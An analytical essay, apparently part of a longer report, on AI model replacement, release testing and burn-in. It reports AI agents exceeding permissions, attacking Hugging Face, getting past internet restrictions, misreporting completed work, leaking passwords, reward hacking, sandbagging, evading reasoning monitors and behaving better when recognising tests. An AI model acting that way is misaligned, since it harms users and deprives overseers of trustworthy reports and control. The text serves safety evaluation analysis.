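To measure the effect of a model's newness, researchers would have to compare customers using the same version. A provider could switch a random half of its business customers to a new model now and the rest three months later. In the fourth month, all of them would be using the same weights, but only half would have three months' experience with them. If agents took more unauthorized actions per hour of use for the customers who had just switched, the difference would have to come from customers' prompts, permissions and habits, not from the model's capability.

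This design would miss faults that the provider had already repaired for everyone before the second group switched. Researchers could look for those by comparing the first group's failure rates in the first week and the twelfth. The provider would have to give agents similar tasks throughout and monitor them equally closely. Otherwise, a fall in the rate could mean that customers had stopped assigning risky work, or that the provider was monitoring the agents less closely.

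Comparing different versions is harder because, on any given day, the younger of two models is also the later release and usually the more capable one. Researchers could separate age from capability by including a small model released this month and a large one released last year. If capability drives unauthorized actions, the large model should do worse under the same conditions, and if newness does, the small one should. AISI's simulation would be a good starting point for testing the effect of capability, but testing the effect of newness requires records from actual service.

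### Who was looking

New models also get the most attention. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, includes 18 cases from METR's own capability tests. After finding more than 100 solutions that they judged to be cheating, METR staff chose these cases as the most interesting in a quick review. Only models that METR tested could appear in them.

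Suppose a new model and an old one both take one unauthorized action per 10,000 hours. Testers run the new model for 100,000 hours and detect nine of its ten unauthorized actions. Customers use the old one for a million hours and detect only one of its 100. The new model then has nine times as many reported incidents, although the old one took ten times as many unauthorized actions. As with California's test cars, the counts are misleading without the amount of use and, in this case, how closely people were watching.

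Closer inspection can also change the count for a single incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices studying the Hugging Face attack. Previous accounts had suggested that one or two agents were responsible, but the investigation found about 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The attack could therefore count as one failure or about 700. Similarly, AISI's 19 actions came from "a few connected behaviors".

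Some failures in ordinary use are discovered only because someone installed a monitor. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a company's coding assistant that sent passwords to an outside AI service in ten sessions over three weeks. The security company NordLayer found the leak because its product was monitoring the sessions. NordLayer has a commercial reason to publicize such cases, but companies without monitoring would have had little chance of noticing a similar leak.

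The bias does not always make new models look worse. Before the July attack, OpenAI monitored the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents but not of the agents in the hacking test, so it watched some of its riskiest activity less closely than routine work. Victims can also discover an attack whether or not the developer is monitoring its agents. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents.

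Slow disclosure can make new models look safer than they are. In Manifold's ledger, the median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, almost as long as the 75 days between the system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2. If that delay is typical, customers may learn about an incident from a model's first week only when its successor is released. A count of disclosed incidents made then would include many of the old model's early failures and almost none of the new one's.

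## GPT-6.1 Astra and testing before release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. On 28 September the company confirmed that it had cancelled the release because of problems in internal tests. The objection to scheduled replacement depends on the possibility that a successor is worse than the model it replaces, and GPT-6.1 Astra was worse in some respects. But OpenAI found the faults before any public release, which counts against the premise that testing leaves early failures in place.

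### Why OpenAI cancelled the release

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short of the company's standard in two ways. It sometimes carried on with a task without asking the user's permission, and it used outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It was also more deceptive than the earlier model in OpenAI's tests, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* reports that it obscured what it had done and implied that it had or had not completed certain tasks.

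GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in another respect, as it was less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, or stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it was difficult to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permissions. A persistent agent that lacks a password may look for another way in, whereas giving up would do no damage. The improvement and the fault may therefore have had the same cause, and a test that counted only completed tasks would have favoured the new version. OpenAI had made that kind of mistake in April 2025, when it let good user ratings outweigh its testers' doubts.

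OpenAI had unusually strong reasons for caution this time. It had just paused much of the work on its most capable models after an agent got past its internet restrictions. It also already had a very new model in service, so cancelling the update was a smaller loss than cancelling a long-awaited flagship would have been. The case shows that OpenAI can reject a version, but it is weak evidence of how often the company would.

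Outside experts welcomed the decision to halt the rollout. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that such decisions should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily remove its cause. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but said OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

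OpenAI kept part of the 6.1 series after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October, covers GPT-6.1 Terra and includes tests of whether the model respects warnings and deceives users. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then resumed training its most capable models, with their internet access cut off.

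It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra is free of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. It is more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, which resembles the earlier honesty problem. It did better in an outside test by the startup Gray Swan, which measured how often models exploit gaps in a scoring system to get a high score without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model tested, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. But a model can avoid that kind of cheating and still exceed its permissions or give a misleading account of its work.

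### How burn-in works for hardware

Burn-in is worthwhile when an item's failure rate starts high and falls, and when a failure in service costs more than one on the test bench. If the rate is constant, tested units are no more reliable than untested ones. If it only rises, burn-in uses up the time when the units are most reliable. Most research on burn-in, which Block and Savits surveyed in 1997, assumes a bathtub curve and calculates when to stop testing. Testing past the point where the failure rate levels off brings no benefit.

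Cha and Finkelstein, in *Stochastically Ordered Subpopulations and Optimal Burn-in Procedure*, instead start from why the failure rate falls, treating a batch as a mixture of strong and weak units that look alike. In their procedure, staff run each unit for a set time, patch it after every failure, and then discard any unit that has failed more than n times, because it is probably weak.

Staff can make two mistakes, discarding a strong unit or keeping a weak one. Let S and W be the average number of failures that strong and weak units have during burn-in, and let w₁ and w₂ be the weights given to the two mistakes. The best limit n is the largest whole number that does not exceed

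[W − S + ln(w₁/w₂)] / ln(W/S)

or zero if this is negative. In Cha and Finkelstein's example, strong units fail once on average and weak ones five times, and discarding a strong unit counts four times as much as keeping a weak one. The formula gives 3.3, so staff should keep units that fail up to three times.

| Length of burn-in | Weight on discarding a strong unit | Failures allowed | Strong units discarded | Weak units kept |
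|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 8.0% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 4 | 5.3% | 2.9% |

*Calculated from the failure rates in Cha and Finkelstein's example. The first row uses their weights and length.*

With a fixed length of burn-in, a stricter limit catches more weak units but also rejects more strong ones. Doubling the length reduces both mistakes, because the difference between the groups has more time to show. But it also costs more and wears the strong units. Cha and Finkelstein therefore also choose the length and limit together to minimize repairs during a mission. They recommend this mainly where even a repairable failure would be very undesirable, as in some military missions.

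### When every copy is the same

All copies of a model share the same faults, so a developer that finds a fault in testing has to repair it for every copy or reject the whole version. OpenAI did both in the autumn of 2026, when it rejected GPT-6.1 Astra and adjusted GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals before release.

A developer can still select among versions. Suppose a quarter of the versions it trains are bad, and its tests are as accurate as the burn-in in the second row of the table. It would reject about 28% of its versions, and only 4% of those it released would be bad, which is a large improvement. The remaining mistakes matter more than they do for hardware, though, because a bad version that passes the tests goes to all the developer's users, while a few weak drives that pass burn-in affect only the customers who buy them.

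A developer that rejects a new version also needs another model for people to use. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, GPT-6 Astra was 25 days old and could stay in use. If a rule had required OpenAI to retire GPT-6 Astra in October, it would have had to release a model that had failed its tests, return to an older one, or offer its customers less. In the invented example, a developer with one candidate ready at each retirement date would face this choice more than a quarter of the time. The rule could allow an extension whenever a successor fails its tests, but a company that wanted to keep a popular model could then set tests that its successors were likely to fail.

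The best length of testing depends on how quickly it turns up faults that developers can repair. In the running example, a new version's excess failure rate starts at 2 incidents a month and falls as exp(−t/2). If testers can reproduce ordinary use perfectly, and each month's worth of testing costs as much as half an incident, they should stop when

2·exp(−b/2) = 0.5

which gives b ≈ 2.8 months. By then, 3 of the 4 early incidents have occurred in testing. Counting the cost of the tests, each switch costs the equivalent of 2.4 incidents, so the best replacement interval falls from 20 months to about 15.

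If the tests can reproduce only half of the early failures, it makes sense to stop testing after about 1.4 months, and 3 of the 4 early incidents still reach users. Poor tests justify a shorter testing period because the extra months mostly repeat what the tests have already covered. The developer would gain more by making the tests resemble real use than by testing for longer.

Testing does not wear a model out, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once, so nearly three months' worth of ordinary programming tasks might take an afternoon. The limits on testing come from the tasks, the people using the model and the model's reaction to being tested.

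### How OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, went through several stages that resemble burn-in. Internal testers checked it against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) from earlier testing periods, and OpenAI used automated attackers to look for new ones. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

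Rerunning old attacks lets a developer apply what it learned from earlier models with little effort, but the results can be falsely reassuring. If each of 20 jailbreaks had an independent 8.5% chance of working on Astra, an attacker who tried them all would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real jailbreaks often resemble one another, so the true figure could be lower. OpenAI also monitors accounts for repeated attempts.

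OpenAI looked for faults in ordinary work by running a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. If a fault never appeared in 54,000 representative tasks, one could be 95% confident that it affected fewer than one task in 18,000. Such a fault could still cause more than 500 failures a day in a product that handled ten million tasks daily. OpenAI's programmers may also use an agent quite differently from a hospital or a school.

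Outside evaluators run tests that the developer did not design. According to OpenAI's system card, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, both examined Astra's alignment. The institute found the unrequested supply-chain attacks, although Astra had always stayed in scope in OpenAI's own new test. OpenAI released Astra anyway, with safeguards. An outside evaluator can therefore find a serious problem without being able to stop a release, which is a reason for the independent oversight that Barez wants.

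Limited access puts a model into real use while the developer can still watch most of what happens. OpenAI at first reserved Astra's most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it planned to offer fewer refusals of hacking requests only to a separately approved group, as thezvi reports. Skilled testers may find misuses that the developer did not foresee, but they are less likely to show what happens when a tired office worker approves everything an agent proposes.

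The last stage was a gradual rollout. Selected organizations got Astra on 3 September, and OpenAI planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers over the following days. Even a short first stage can expose common faults. If the early customers gave Astra 300,000 tasks, a fault that affects one task in 100,000 would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Someone would still have to recognize it as a fault and report it before the next group received the model.

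A small first group of customers may also miss faults that appear only when many agents run together. Baronchelli told the Science Media Centre that testing agents one at a time cannot always predict how they will behave together, because the size of the group can change the outcome. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents. A customer who runs three agents might never see behaviour that appears when another runs a thousand, so a developer would need to increase the number of agents it tests together as well as the number of customers.

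### Flaws that need long use

A short rollout cannot expose a flaw that takes months to do harm, no matter how many people use the model. The dependence alleged in the GPT-4o lawsuits took months to form, and no stage of Astra's release lasted long enough to reveal something similar.

Developers can speed up some of this. They can give an agent a year's worth of simulated notes as its memory, or have software play a distressed user in a very long conversation. OpenAI tested Astra's handling of mental health with simulated users designed to make the conversations difficult. Such tests can expose safeguards that weaken after hundreds of messages. Because a simulated user has no friendships or life outside the conversation, the tests reveal much less about how a real person's life changes after six months of relying on a chatbot.

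A longer period of limited access would help, but it delays the benefits of a better model and leaves more people using the old one. The delay need not apply to everyone. A provider could give a new version to a small group of consenting adults several months before other users, interview them regularly and compare them with people who kept the old version. This would be practical if models were replaced yearly, but if a new version came out every two months, the group would still be in its early months with one model when the next arrived.

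### Models that recognize a test

Unlike a hard drive, an AI model might behave better during a test if it recognizes that it is being tested. It might also hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI admitted in Astra's system card that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging, according to Transformer's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra, launched on Thursday, is “the world’s most intelligent and aligned model.”* Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was "very worried" that Astra was already sandbagging on safety tasks it disliked. OpenAI considers the model's underlying alignment the main protection and monitoring its reasoning an additional one.

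A new model can seem safer than the one it replaces, even if it is more dangerous, because it is better at recognizing tests. Suppose the old version oversteps its permissions in 5% of real tasks, but recognizes 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will measure a rate of 0.5%, however many tests they run. If the new version oversteps in 8% of real tasks but recognizes 95% of tests, its measured rate will be 0.4%. A developer that relied on these rates would release the new version as an improvement, even though it oversteps more often in real tasks.

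thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to recognize tests distorted the ones that measured whether it could help someone make biological weapons. OpenAI's own tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. Sandbagging could explain the disagreement, but so could differences between the tests. SecureBio, another outside evaluator, found improvements in some areas and declines in others, and two experts judged the model weak at devising threats.

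Tests built from real work, such as OpenAI's Codex simulation, may be harder for a model to recognize. Monitoring a model in real use avoids this problem because there is no test to recognize, but the model may still behave differently if it notices the monitor. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, so developers also need to check what an agent did to files and accounts.

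If an older version has worked for a year in thousands of companies without overstepping its permissions, it has a record on real tasks that longer testing cannot easily give its successor. For failures that somebody would have noticed, that record is better evidence than a slightly higher test score from a model that can tell when it is being tested.
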